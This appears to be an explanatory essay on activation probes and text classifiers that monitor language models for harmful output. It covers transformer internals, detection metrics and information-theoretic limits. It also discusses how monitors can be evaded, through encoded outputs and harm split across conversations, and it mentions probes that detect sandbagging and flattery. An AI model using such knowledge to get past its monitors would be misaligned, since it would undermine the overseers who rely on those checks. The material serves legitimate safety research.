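# Why final-layer activations must encode a harmful output, and why that may not help early detection

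## How a language model produces text and what a monitor can read

Companies that sell access to language models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent or writing working attack code. Determined users still find prompts that get past this training, so the companies add monitors. Some monitors read only the text that goes in and comes out. An activation monitor detects harmful behaviour by reading activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as the model runs. Google DeepMind runs activation monitors in Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which Anthropic tried one on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

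The method is appealing partly because the model computes every word from the activations of its last layer, so those activations should also contain anything harmful that a reader could find in the text. Whether this helps catch harm early is much less clear, and depends on how the model produces a response from a prompt.

### One token through the network

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word; in English most common words are single tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example context "So long and thanks for". With a toy four-word vocabulary, the model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

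The model produces these probabilities in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. The pass begins with the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for the token "for" and combines it with information about the token's position to get a vector of fixed length. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Other models have from 12 layers to 96 or more.

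Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum upwards. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the activation after layer ℓ at token position t, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention output + feed-forward output.

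So the activation at any layer is the original embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added.

The feed-forward part is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For every position, the layer computes three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. A mask blocks later positions, so an activation at position five can carry information only about positions one to five. The last token of a prompt is the only prompt position with access to the whole prompt.

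At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final-layer activation by another table, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits u into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

In the toy example, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the four probabilities above. The software that runs the model then "samples" a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can make less probable tokens more or less likely to be drawn by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's calculation, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Operators can also take the most probable token every time, so that the same prompt always gives the same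 text, but this tends to produce dull, repetitive prose and is not the usual practice.

The randomness matters for monitoring because a final-layer activation determines only the probabilities of the next token, and a random draw then picks the token. The same prompt can lead to "all" on one run and "the" on another, and the two responses may then continue quite differently.

### The loop that writes a response

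The model adds the sampled token to the end of the text and runs again to produce the next one. It repeats this until it produces a special token that marks the end of the response. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes the two phases into which engineers divide this process. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt and produces the first token of the response. In the second, called decoding, it produces one more token per forward pass, so a response of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

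During prefill, the model processes the prompt tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in memory, so it does not have to recompute the whole text at each step. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes each decoding step as attending to the stored pairs and appending one new key and value at each layer.

Attention in each layer operates on the activations from the layer below, so the stored keys and values derive from the embedding and every layer except the last. Later forward passes don't use a final-layer activation directly. It affects the rest of the response only through the token that the software samples from it. If the model computes the direction of its answer while processing the prompt, that information reaches later tokens through the stored keys and values or through the sampled tokens.

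### Probes and text classifiers

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and returns a score for some property. The simplest version is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · h(ℓ, t) + b).

To train a linear probe, researchers run the language model on texts they have labelled harmful or harmless, save the activations, and adjust the probe's weights w and bias b until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model does not change. Kramár and colleagues use activations from one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their basic linear probe averages its output over all the tokens of the prompt. If the score passes a threshold, the system can interrupt the model.

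A probe that performs well shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, such as the frequency of certain words. Whether the model uses the property hardly matters for a safety filter, which is meant to detect harm rather than explain the model. Reliance on a correlate matters a lot, because a probe that has learned to detect alarming vocabulary will miss a harmful request written in bland words.

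Monitors also differ in which tokens they read. Many read only the prompt, and often only its last token, for the reason given above. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) trains a linear probe on activations from just before decoding to predict whether the prompt will lead to a harmful response, which is pre-generation detection in the strict sense. Other monitors classify the prompt itself. Kramár and colleagues detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and the probes in *Before the Last Token* (2026) sort prompts into safe and unsafe. A model may well refuse an unsafe prompt, so a probe that is excellent at recognising unsafe prompts can still be poor at predicting what the model will write.

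Other monitors check the response as the model generates it. *AERIC* (2026) describes one that takes the activation at each decoding step, together with a stored summary of the prompt, and needs no extra run of the language model. The Anthropic probe also produces a score at every token of the response. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, but it has to score unfinished ones. If two responses share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score on that opening towards 0.5. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, and average its raw output over 16 tokens to reduce the effect of isolated spikes. The probe is designed to keep its score low until something harmful appears, which is sensible for a filter, but not to predict harm from the opening.

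A text classifier is a separate model that reads the text but not the main model's activations. It may be a language model given instructions or a model trained for the job. Anthropic's "exchange classifier" is a trained one. It first checks the prompt alone, then scores the response together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, while the main model is still writing. Text classifiers can therefore work at the same moments as activation monitors. Operators also combine the two, for instance by running a probe that uses little compute on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones to a text classifier.

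### Two senses of "early"

The activations form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Here is a corner of the grid for the example above, in a 32-layer model, where the prompt is "So long and thanks for" and the response begins "all the fish".

| | "thanks" (prompt) | "for" (last prompt token) | "all" (response) | "the" (response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampled from the column | none | "all" | "the" | "fish" |
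| Layer 32 (final) | h(32, 4) | h(32, 5) | h(32, 6) | h(32, 7) |
| Layer 16 | h(16, 4) | h(16, 5) | h(16, 6) | h(16, 7) |
| Layer 1 | h(1, 4) | h(1, 5) | h(1, 6) | h(1, 7) |
| Embedding | h(0, 4) | h(0, 5) | h(0, 6) | h(0, 7) |

The model fills each column from the bottom up. It can fill the prompt columns in parallel, but it cannot start on a response column until it has sampled the token at the bottom of that column. The activation that yields a token is in the previous token's column, so the activation that yields "all" is in the column for "for".

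"Earlier in depth" means lower in a column. A probe at layer 16 gives its result before layers 17 to 32 have run on the same token, which is about half a forward pass sooner than a probe at layer 32. "Earlier in time" means further to the left, at an earlier token, and can give a result hundreds of passes sooner. The two are independent. A probe on the final layer at the last prompt token is as late as possible in depth, but it runs before the first word of the response appears. If a probe instead reads layer 1 at the five-hundredth token of the response, it is early in depth, but the user may already have read most of the answer.

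How early a monitor must detect harm depends on when a safeguard can act. The safeguard can refuse the request once the prompt columns are full, before generation starts. After each new column during generation, it can stop the response, steer it, or go back and sample again. In Anthropic's system, a single flag blocks everything that would follow. If the operator shows the text to the user as the model writes it, the safeguard can't recall the part already shown. If the operator holds the response back until it is complete, the monitor can also use the whole grid to check it before release. Models that act as agents write tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An alarm at the final token of a tool call still comes in time if the software waits for the monitor before executing the command.

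### Measuring a detector

Researchers most often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports values between 0.878 and 0.931 for probes on XSTest, a set of prompts where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. The best classifier using the words alone reached 0.728.

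AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient when comparing detectors but a weakness when deploying one. Suppose detector A scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless case and the other 10% below all of them. Detector B scores every harmful case above 90% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a threshold where only one harmless case in a thousand raises an alarm, detector A catches 90% of harmful cases and detector B catches none.

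Monitors can be compared by their recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches when it may flag only a set share of harmless ones. That set share has to be small because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms fall to about 1,000. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because a monitor that never flags anything would be right on 99.99% of these requests. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

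A probe with a good AUROC can still have a high false-positive rate on difficult cases. Depending on the model, the probes that did well on XSTest flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts from another set, OR-Bench. These results use the probes' default threshold, which the researchers had not tuned on any data.

A monitor that scores every token has 1,000 chances to be wrong on a response of 1,000 tokens. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, therefore count false alarms by response. They first choose what share of harmless responses may raise any alarm. They then find the lowest threshold that stays within this limit on one set of responses, and use the same threshold when they test the monitor on another set.

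## The argument that the final layer must encode a harmful output

Written out in full, the argument that final-layer activations must contain any harm in the text has three premises:

1. At each position, the model computes the probabilities of the next token as softmax(W·h), where W is the unembedding matrix and h is the final-layer activation after a last rescaling step.
2. These probabilities, together with the choices the software makes when it samples from them, determine the text of the response.
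3. Whether a response is harmful depends only on its text.

Therefore, a perfect detector exists, meaning a function of the final-layer activations and the sampling choices that correctly classifies every response as harmful or harmless.

The formula for the probabilities is standard. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) uses it to describe transformers in general. The claims about sampling and harm need more care. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion helps a safeguard much less than it seems to.

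### Decode, then judge

The simplest way to prove that the detector exists is to build it. Take the final-layer activations for a whole response, one per token. Multiply each by W, apply softmax, and repeat the software's random draws to get the tokens. Then give the resulting text to a judge J, which could be a person or a classifier, and report J's verdict:

detector(activations, draws) = J(decode(activations, draws)).

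This detector agrees with J on every response, so it has the same recall and false-positive rate. If J misses a threat phrased as a joke, the detector misses it too. It is a text classifier with an extra step in front, and there is no reason to build it because the software already has the tokens and can pass them to J directly.

If the software always picks the most probable token, a detector can work out the tokens from the final-layer activations alone. With ordinary sampling, it also needs the random draws used to choose them. Once it can work out the tokens, it could reach the same verdict from them without using the activations.

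The same construction works for any property of a text, so it also proves that the final-layer activations "encode" whether the response contains a spelling mistake, whether a proof in it is valid, and whether it has an even number of letters. The token embeddings at the bottom of the network encode all this too, in the same sense. J is the only part of the construction that has to do with harm, and it alone separates harmful responses from harmless ones. People who say that a model's activations encode harm usually mean that the model computes something like a harm score which a small probe could pick out. That stronger claim may well be true, but it takes experiments to establish and doesn't follow from the formula for the next token.

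### A model with four tokens

For example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers and its vocabulary has four tokens, A to D. If the final-layer activation at some position is h = (2, 1), the model computes each token's logit by multiplying each number in h by the corresponding number in that token's row of W and adding the results.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
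| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.66 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 |

The exponentials of the four logits are about 7.39, 2.72, 20.09 and 0.14, which add up to about 30.33. Token C therefore gets a probability of 20.09/30.33, or 0.66.

Now suppose that someone sees only the probabilities and wants to recover h. The logarithm of each probability is the token's logit minus log(30.33). That last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

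log p(C) − log p(B) = 3 − 1 = 2

log p(C) − log p(A) = 3 − 2 = 1

The rows for C and B differ by (1, 0), so the difference between their logits, 2, is the first number in h. The rows for C and A differ by (0, 1), so the difference between their logits, 1, is the second number, which gives h = (2, 1). In this example, the activation and the probabilities contain the same information, so the final layer holds nothing about the next token that the logits lack.

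*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. If h has D numbers, the log-probabilities of D + 1 tokens are normally enough to recover h, up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, the paper estimates that about 4,600 log-probabilities are needed.

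Recovering h from the probabilities works only if the rows of W differ from each other in enough independent directions. If every row of W in the example had a zero in second place, then h = (2, 1) and h = (2, 7) would give identical probabilities, and the second number could be anything without affecting the text. Real vocabularies are many times larger than D, so this condition is usually easy to satisfy, although Nazir and colleagues found that a badly chosen set of tokens came close to failing. They got better results with D + 100 tokens picked at random. The rescaling before W also discards the overall size of the raw activation, so a probe that reads the activation before this step can use one number that the logits don't reflect.

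The probabilities contain far more information than the text, however. A reader sees that the model wrote C, but can't tell whether D had a probability of 0.004 or 0.04. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from these exact probabilities. It recovered 24% of the test prompts word for word from the probabilities at a single position in Llama 2 Chat, and 51% from those at 64 positions. A final-layer activation can thus hold a good deal of information about the prompt, and a trained probe might use it to recognise something that a judge of the response alone would miss. But the reconstruction result is an experimental finding about one family of models, and the detector in the argument uses only the decoded tokens.

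### One activation gives the odds for one token

The premise that probabilities and sampling choices determine the text is true of a whole response, but a single activation, such as the one at the end of the prompt, does not determine the response. If token A in the example started a refusal and token C started a recipe for poison, the same h would lead to the refusal in about one run in four and to the recipe in about two runs in three.

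The detector therefore needs the whole row of final-layer activations, and compressing the row into a single vector can lose relevant information. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) inserted personal information into half of a set of long documents and tested whether classifiers could detect it. A small network that read the average of Qwen3.5-9B's final-layer activations was right 72% of the time. A classifier that used attention to weigh the positions separately was right on all 100 test documents.

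Applying the formula softmax(W·h) to the final-layer activation h gives a detector a lead of only one token over a judge of the text. Suppose the response so far is harmless and would become harmful only if the next token were C. Before that token is sampled, the detector can compute from h that the probability of C is 0.66. To look two tokens ahead, it would have to add each possible next token to the text and run the model again. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an exact answer takes 100,000 more forward passes, each of which uses the model's stored keys and values as well as its final layer.

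Engineers trying to speed up language models have run into the same limit. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in a single pass. Some draft models work from the main model's final-layer activations. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes these activations as "inherently limited to the next token" and says that predicting the token after that from them alone is a significant challenge. In its example, the main model has read "How can" and sampled "I". The activations for "How" and "can" contain no record of that draw, so the draft model also needs the embedding of "I". EAGLE-3 replaces the final-layer activations with a mixture from low, middle and high layers. It runs about 1.4 times as fast as its predecessor, but the training method changed at the same time, so the speedup can't all be attributed to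 the mixture.

### How the final layer affects later tokens

In a standard transformer, the final-layer activation affects later tokens only through the token sampled from it. It is therefore not the natural place to look for plans that the model carries forward, even though it is the most fully processed activation.

Later tokens read position t only through its stored keys and values. In the equations that Barez and colleagues give for a transformer layer, the layer computes these from its input:

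key(ℓ, t) = K(ℓ) · h(ℓ−1, t)

value(ℓ, t) = V(ℓ) · h(ℓ−1, t)

K(ℓ) and V(ℓ) are tables of weights in layer ℓ. In a model with L layers, the top layer uses h(L−1, t). No layer uses h(L, t), because that would require a layer L + 1, which the model doesn't have.

If someone overwrote h(L, t) with random numbers just after the draw, the rest of the response would not change, provided the later draws were the same. If they instead overwrote h(L−1, t) before the top layer computed its keys and values, every later token could change.

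Tirosh and colleagues quantify how little information this route can carry. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but the difference gives some idea of how much the model can compute in its final layer without passing it on.

A final-layer probe may still be able to forecast something about the rest of the response, because information about it can survive from the layer below. Each layer adds to the sum below it, so h(L, t) includes h(L−1, t), which later tokens use through the top layer's keys and values. But ordinary training does nothing to keep that information in the final layer. During training, h(L, t) affects only the prediction of the next token, so errors on later tokens can't be traced back through it. The top layer can therefore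 overwrite anything that doesn't help with that prediction.

An older experiment, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), is consistent with this. The researchers tested how well they could predict the tokens beyond the next one from a single activation in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. In their best method, they copied the activation into an unrelated text and let the model continue. For example, if the original text was "Madison Square Garden is located in", they checked whether the model would now write "New York City". At the best layers, this gave the right later token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a table of which token tends to follow which. Accuracy peaked at layer 14, halfway through the model. They tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier, and GPT-J is small and old by today's standards.

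Some newer models complicate the point about training. Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 have an extra layer for speculative decoding, which combines the final-layer activation at each position with the embedding of the next token to predict the token after that. Zhang and colleagues explain that the developers train this layer jointly with the rest of the model. Errors in predicting the token after next can then reach the final layer, so training does push it to keep some information about later text. The classifier that found the personal information in long documents was built from this kind of layer. The text still depends on the final layer in the same way, though, because the main model checks each drafted token and the rule for accepting drafts leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged.

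Some other designs do not follow the rule at all. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposed a transformer in which any layer can use past activations from any other layer, including the final one. Tirosh and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters that pass forward a trimmed version of the next-token probabilities with each sampled token. In such models, the final layer feeds directly into the rest of the response, so it would be a much more sensible place to look for a forecast.

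### Whether harm depends only on the text

The remaining premise is that harmfulness is a function of the text. It fails if "harmful" means "leads to harm".

A nurse may ask what dose of a common painkiller damages the liver in order to treat a patient, and someone else may ask in order to poison a relative. If they type the same question and get the same answer, any function of the text must give the same result for both. Reading the model's activations doesn't help, because the model computes them from the tokens in its context. They contain no information about the person asking beyond what is in the conversation and the operator's instructions.

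Operators can get around this in two ways. One is to use information from outside the conversation, such as whether an account belongs to a hospital. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) recommends something similar, arguing that filtering is a computer security problem and that access controls for different users are part of the answer. The other is to define "harmful" as "of a kind that we won't give to anyone". Harmfulness then depends on the text by definition and the premise is true, but the policy must either refuse the nurse or serve the poisoner. Most datasets used to train monitors take this second approach, since the people labelling them see only the text.

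Harm can also be spread over several answers, each acceptable by itself. This is manageable within one conversation, because a text classifier can read the earlier turns, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends for this reason, and the model's activations also depend on those turns. If the answers come from separate conversations, no single text contains the harm, and no activation does either, because the model doesn't have the other conversations in its context. A monitor would have to keep records across conversations. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the danger varies a lot from case to case, since the user must already know how to combine the answers.

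The judge may also be unable to read the text. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a judge that sees only the output string must allow everything or block everything under three assumptions: the model can carry out any reversible encoding, the user may know how to reverse an encoding the judge has never seen, and an encoded harmful text counts as harmful. Under these assumptions, every string the judge would like to allow could be an encoded harmful text. They also note that no general procedure can work out from a program's code what the program will do, so a judge of code can't be right about every program.

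These results are less damaging in practice than they sound. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions for transforming text. The theorem about encodings assumes a judge that sees only the output, so it doesn't apply in its strict form to a judge that also reads the prompt. The theorem about programs assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, although the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is still hard in practice.

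Encoded text is the most interesting of these cases for activation monitors, because a model may have to work out a harmful answer in some plainer form before encoding it. A probe might find that form in the model's activations even when no judge could read the text. *AI Security Leaderboard* similarly describes activation monitors as often harder to bypass than text filters, because they are tied to the model's own computation. Glukhov and colleagues leave such monitors out of their proofs but doubt that anyone could guarantee the monitors' reliability. The argument from the final layer doesn't show whether probes would work on encoded text, because its detector turns the activations back into text for a judge and fails if the judge can't read it.

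There is also some evidence that probes depend on readable text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes meant to detect deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias in models. When the researchers removed the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as telling passages in the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points.

### How good the judges are

Most harmful text, such as a threat, a racist rant or plain instructions for making a bomb, is recognisable to anyone who reads it, and classifiers are fairly good at recognising it too. The exceptions include text that is encoded, split across several conversations or harmful only in the wrong hands. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) compares several classifiers on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for 14 categories of harm. It reports F1, which combines the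 share of harmful examples flagged with the share of flags that are correct. The text classifiers BeaverDam and MD-Judge scored 89.9 and 86.7, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, scored 86.1. LlamaGuard2 did worse, scoring 71.8.

A judge can share most of its computation with the model it monitors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that they retrained only the final layer of a language model to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). The retrained model outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of its size.

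Khatri and colleagues also trained their own probe on BeaverTails. They ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B, took the final-layer activation at the last token of each, and trained a six-layer network to classify it. This probe scored 82.7, while the detector in the argument, which decodes the text and passes it to BeaverDam, would score 89.9 by construction. The probe's result is respectable given that it has 12.6 million parameters and BeaverDam has 7 billion. The lower score doesn't contradict the argument, which establishes only that some function of the activations would do as well as the best judge, not that this network is that function. Llama was also reading texts from a dataset rather than writing its own, so the test is weak evidence of how the probe would perform while a response was still in progress.

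With its premises repaired, the argument shows that any harm a judge can recognise in the text can also be detected from the final-layer activations and the sampled tokens. The detector contains the judge, so it gives the same verdict, either when the model writes the harmful passage or at best one token sooner. A trained probe could do better, since the activations contain more information than the text, or worse, as one did on BeaverTails. Only experiments can settle which.

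## Information that is present and information that can be read cheaply

The argument about the final layer applies equally to every other layer. In a 32-layer model, layers 17 to 32 compute each final-layer activation from the layer-16 activations at the same position and all earlier positions. A detector that reads these layer-16 activations can therefore repeat the computation, get the same next-token probabilities and pass the same text to the judge. A detector that reads layer 1, or only the prompt and the tokens written so far, can do the same, because the model computes everything else from those tokens.

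The argument supports only a weak sense of "encode," and in that sense the final layer has no advantage over the prompt, which is not itself a harm detector. Layers differ in how much computation it takes to determine from their activations whether the output will be harmful.

### Depth adds no information

Information theory has a precise version of this. Let Y be a label for the response, such as harmful or harmless. The entropy H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain Y is, and the mutual information between Y and some other quantity Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty:

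I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

Suppose that half of all requests are prompt A, which gets a harmful response 90% of the time, and half are prompt B, which gets one 10% of the time. Without seeing the prompt, an observer knows only that the chance of harm is 50%, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Seeing the prompt reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits on average, so the prompt carries 0.53 bits about Y. The other 0.47 bits depend on random draws that the software has not made yet.

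The data-processing inequality states that computing something from Z can't increase the information about Y. If row(ℓ) stands for the activations at layer ℓ over all positions of the prompt, and L is the last layer, then

I(Y; row(L)) ≤ I(Y; row(ℓ)) ≤ I(Y; prompt).

*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies the same inequality layer by layer to a simpler kind of network. In the example above, no layer can hold more than 0.53 bits about whether the response will be harmful, however the model processes the prompt.

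In transformers, the three quantities are usually equal. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final-layer activation at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in. The first case is ruled out because we can easily construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. The paper also shows that ordinary training does not move the weights into that set. If every prompt has its own activation, the activation identifies the prompt, so it contains all the information the prompt contains about Y.

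Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no collisions, or pairs with identical activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 at layer 1 and 0.620 at the final layer. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions after rounding activations to 8 bits per number, but a few after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

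The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited precision. A real activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the possible prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber those values, so some of them must share an activation. This hardly matters in practice, since nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. The larger problem is that a difference between activations can be too small or too tangled for a probe to use. When the top layer overwrites information that doesn't help predict the next token, traces of it can survive in this form.

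Nikolaou and colleagues also illustrate the difference between information that is present and information that is easy to read. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from one layer's activations, but it needs the activations at every position. Working from left to right, it runs the model on candidate tokens at each position and keeps the one whose activation matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The theorem implies that the activation at the last position alone would be enough to identify the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for doing that to future work.

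They conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present. This is true of information about the prompt, but it is of little help to an operator, who already has the prompt and wants to know whether the response will be harmful.

### A single position can lack information

The inequality applies to whole rows of activations, but many probes read only one position. For example, if the prompts "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have the same number of tokens, the embedding of the final question mark is identical in both. A probe that reads only this embedding can't tell the prompts apart, whatever the probe's size. From layer 1 on, attention can bring information from the earlier words into that position.

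The information at a single position can therefore grow with depth. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the layer-1 activation at the question mark comes from the embeddings of the whole prompt, not just the one below it. When a probe on one token improves from layer to layer, attention may have brought new information to that position, or the model may have put information already there into a form that is easier to read. A probe that reads every position can help distinguish the two, because it can improve only in the second way.

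### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, because it assumes an observer who can compute anything. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this observer with one who can use only a given class of predictors, V, such as all linear probes or all networks below a certain size. The class must allow the observer to ignore the input, so that extra input never makes predictions worse.

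Each predictor f in V takes an input x and gives a probability to each possible label y. Its loss is −log f[x](y), which is small when it gave the true label a high probability and very large when it was confident and wrong. Xu and colleagues define the remaining uncertainty about Y as the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the infimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y).

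The usable information is then the reduction in this loss that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

With a restricted class, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so they have the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does. A program for classifying ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted version and a lot from the decrypted one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, which learned board games from their rules and a short training algorithm, without any human data. By the classical measures, its weights contain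 almost no information beyond the rules and the algorithm, yet it plays better than any human.

### The exclusive-or example

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can hold a lot of information about a property but little usable information if they encode the property in a highly nonlinear way. This can happen with as few as two bits.

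Suppose a model is advising a patient about a drug, and its activation at some layer consists of two numbers. The first, a, is +1 if the patient needs the drug and −1 if the drug would be dangerous for them. The second, b, is +1 if the response tells the patient to take the drug and −1 if it tells them to avoid it. The four combinations of a and b are equally likely. The advice is harmful when a and b differ, so harm is their "exclusive or".

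| Patient | Advice | a | b | a × b | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the drug | Take it | +1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| Needs the drug | Avoid it | +1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| In danger from the drug | Take it | −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| In danger from the drug | Avoid it | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |

Together, a and b determine whether the advice is harmful, so the activation holds 1 bit about harm. The usual linear probe, called a logistic probe, gives the probability of harm as σ(w₁a + w₂b + c). The terms with a and b each change sign from one harmful row to the other, so they average to zero, and the same is true of the two harmless rows. Raising the probe's score in one harmful row therefore lowers it in the other by the same amount.

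For example, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and c = 0, the probe gives the harmful rows probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the harmless rows 0.5 each. Its average loss is 1.31 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always answering 0.5. No choice of weights does better than always answering 0.5, so the usable information for logistic probes is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Suppose the next layer adds a third number, the product a × b, which is −1 in both harmful rows and +1 in both harmless ones. A probe that computes σ(−5 × a × b) gives the correct answer a probability of 0.993 in every row, and larger weights bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information has stayed at 1 bit.

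The model needs very little computation to do this. For these values, a × b = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1, which a feed-forward network can compute with two hidden units. A probe with two hidden units could do the same at the earlier layer and extract the full bit. So the earlier layer has information about harm that a logistic probe can't use but a slightly larger probe can.

A linear monitor can be useful even when the usable information is zero. An operator could compute a − b and raise an alarm whenever it exceeds 1. This catches the patients who need the drug but are told to avoid it, which is half of the harmful cases, with no false alarms. The usable information is still zero because it averages the loss over all cases, and the score is badly wrong on the other half of the harmful cases. The score's AUROC is only 0.5, so its value shows up only in recall at a fixed false-positive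 rate.

### What a probe's success means

Researchers have since applied the idea of usable information to a dispute over what probes measure. The probes were meant to test whether language models represent grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The standard advice was to keep probes simple, since a powerful probe might learn the grammar by itself and reveal nothing about the model.

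In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected this advice. They argued that a probe estimates mutual information and that, apart from sampling error, its score can only be an underestimate. Researchers should therefore use the best available probe, even if it is complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. They also used the data-processing inequality to show that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Under this definition of information, looking for grammar inside BERT makes no sense, because the answer is known in advance.

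Their experiments showed how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than the word's fastText vector does, but in six of eleven languages the probe on BERT did slightly worse or no better. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited training data, and called for a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

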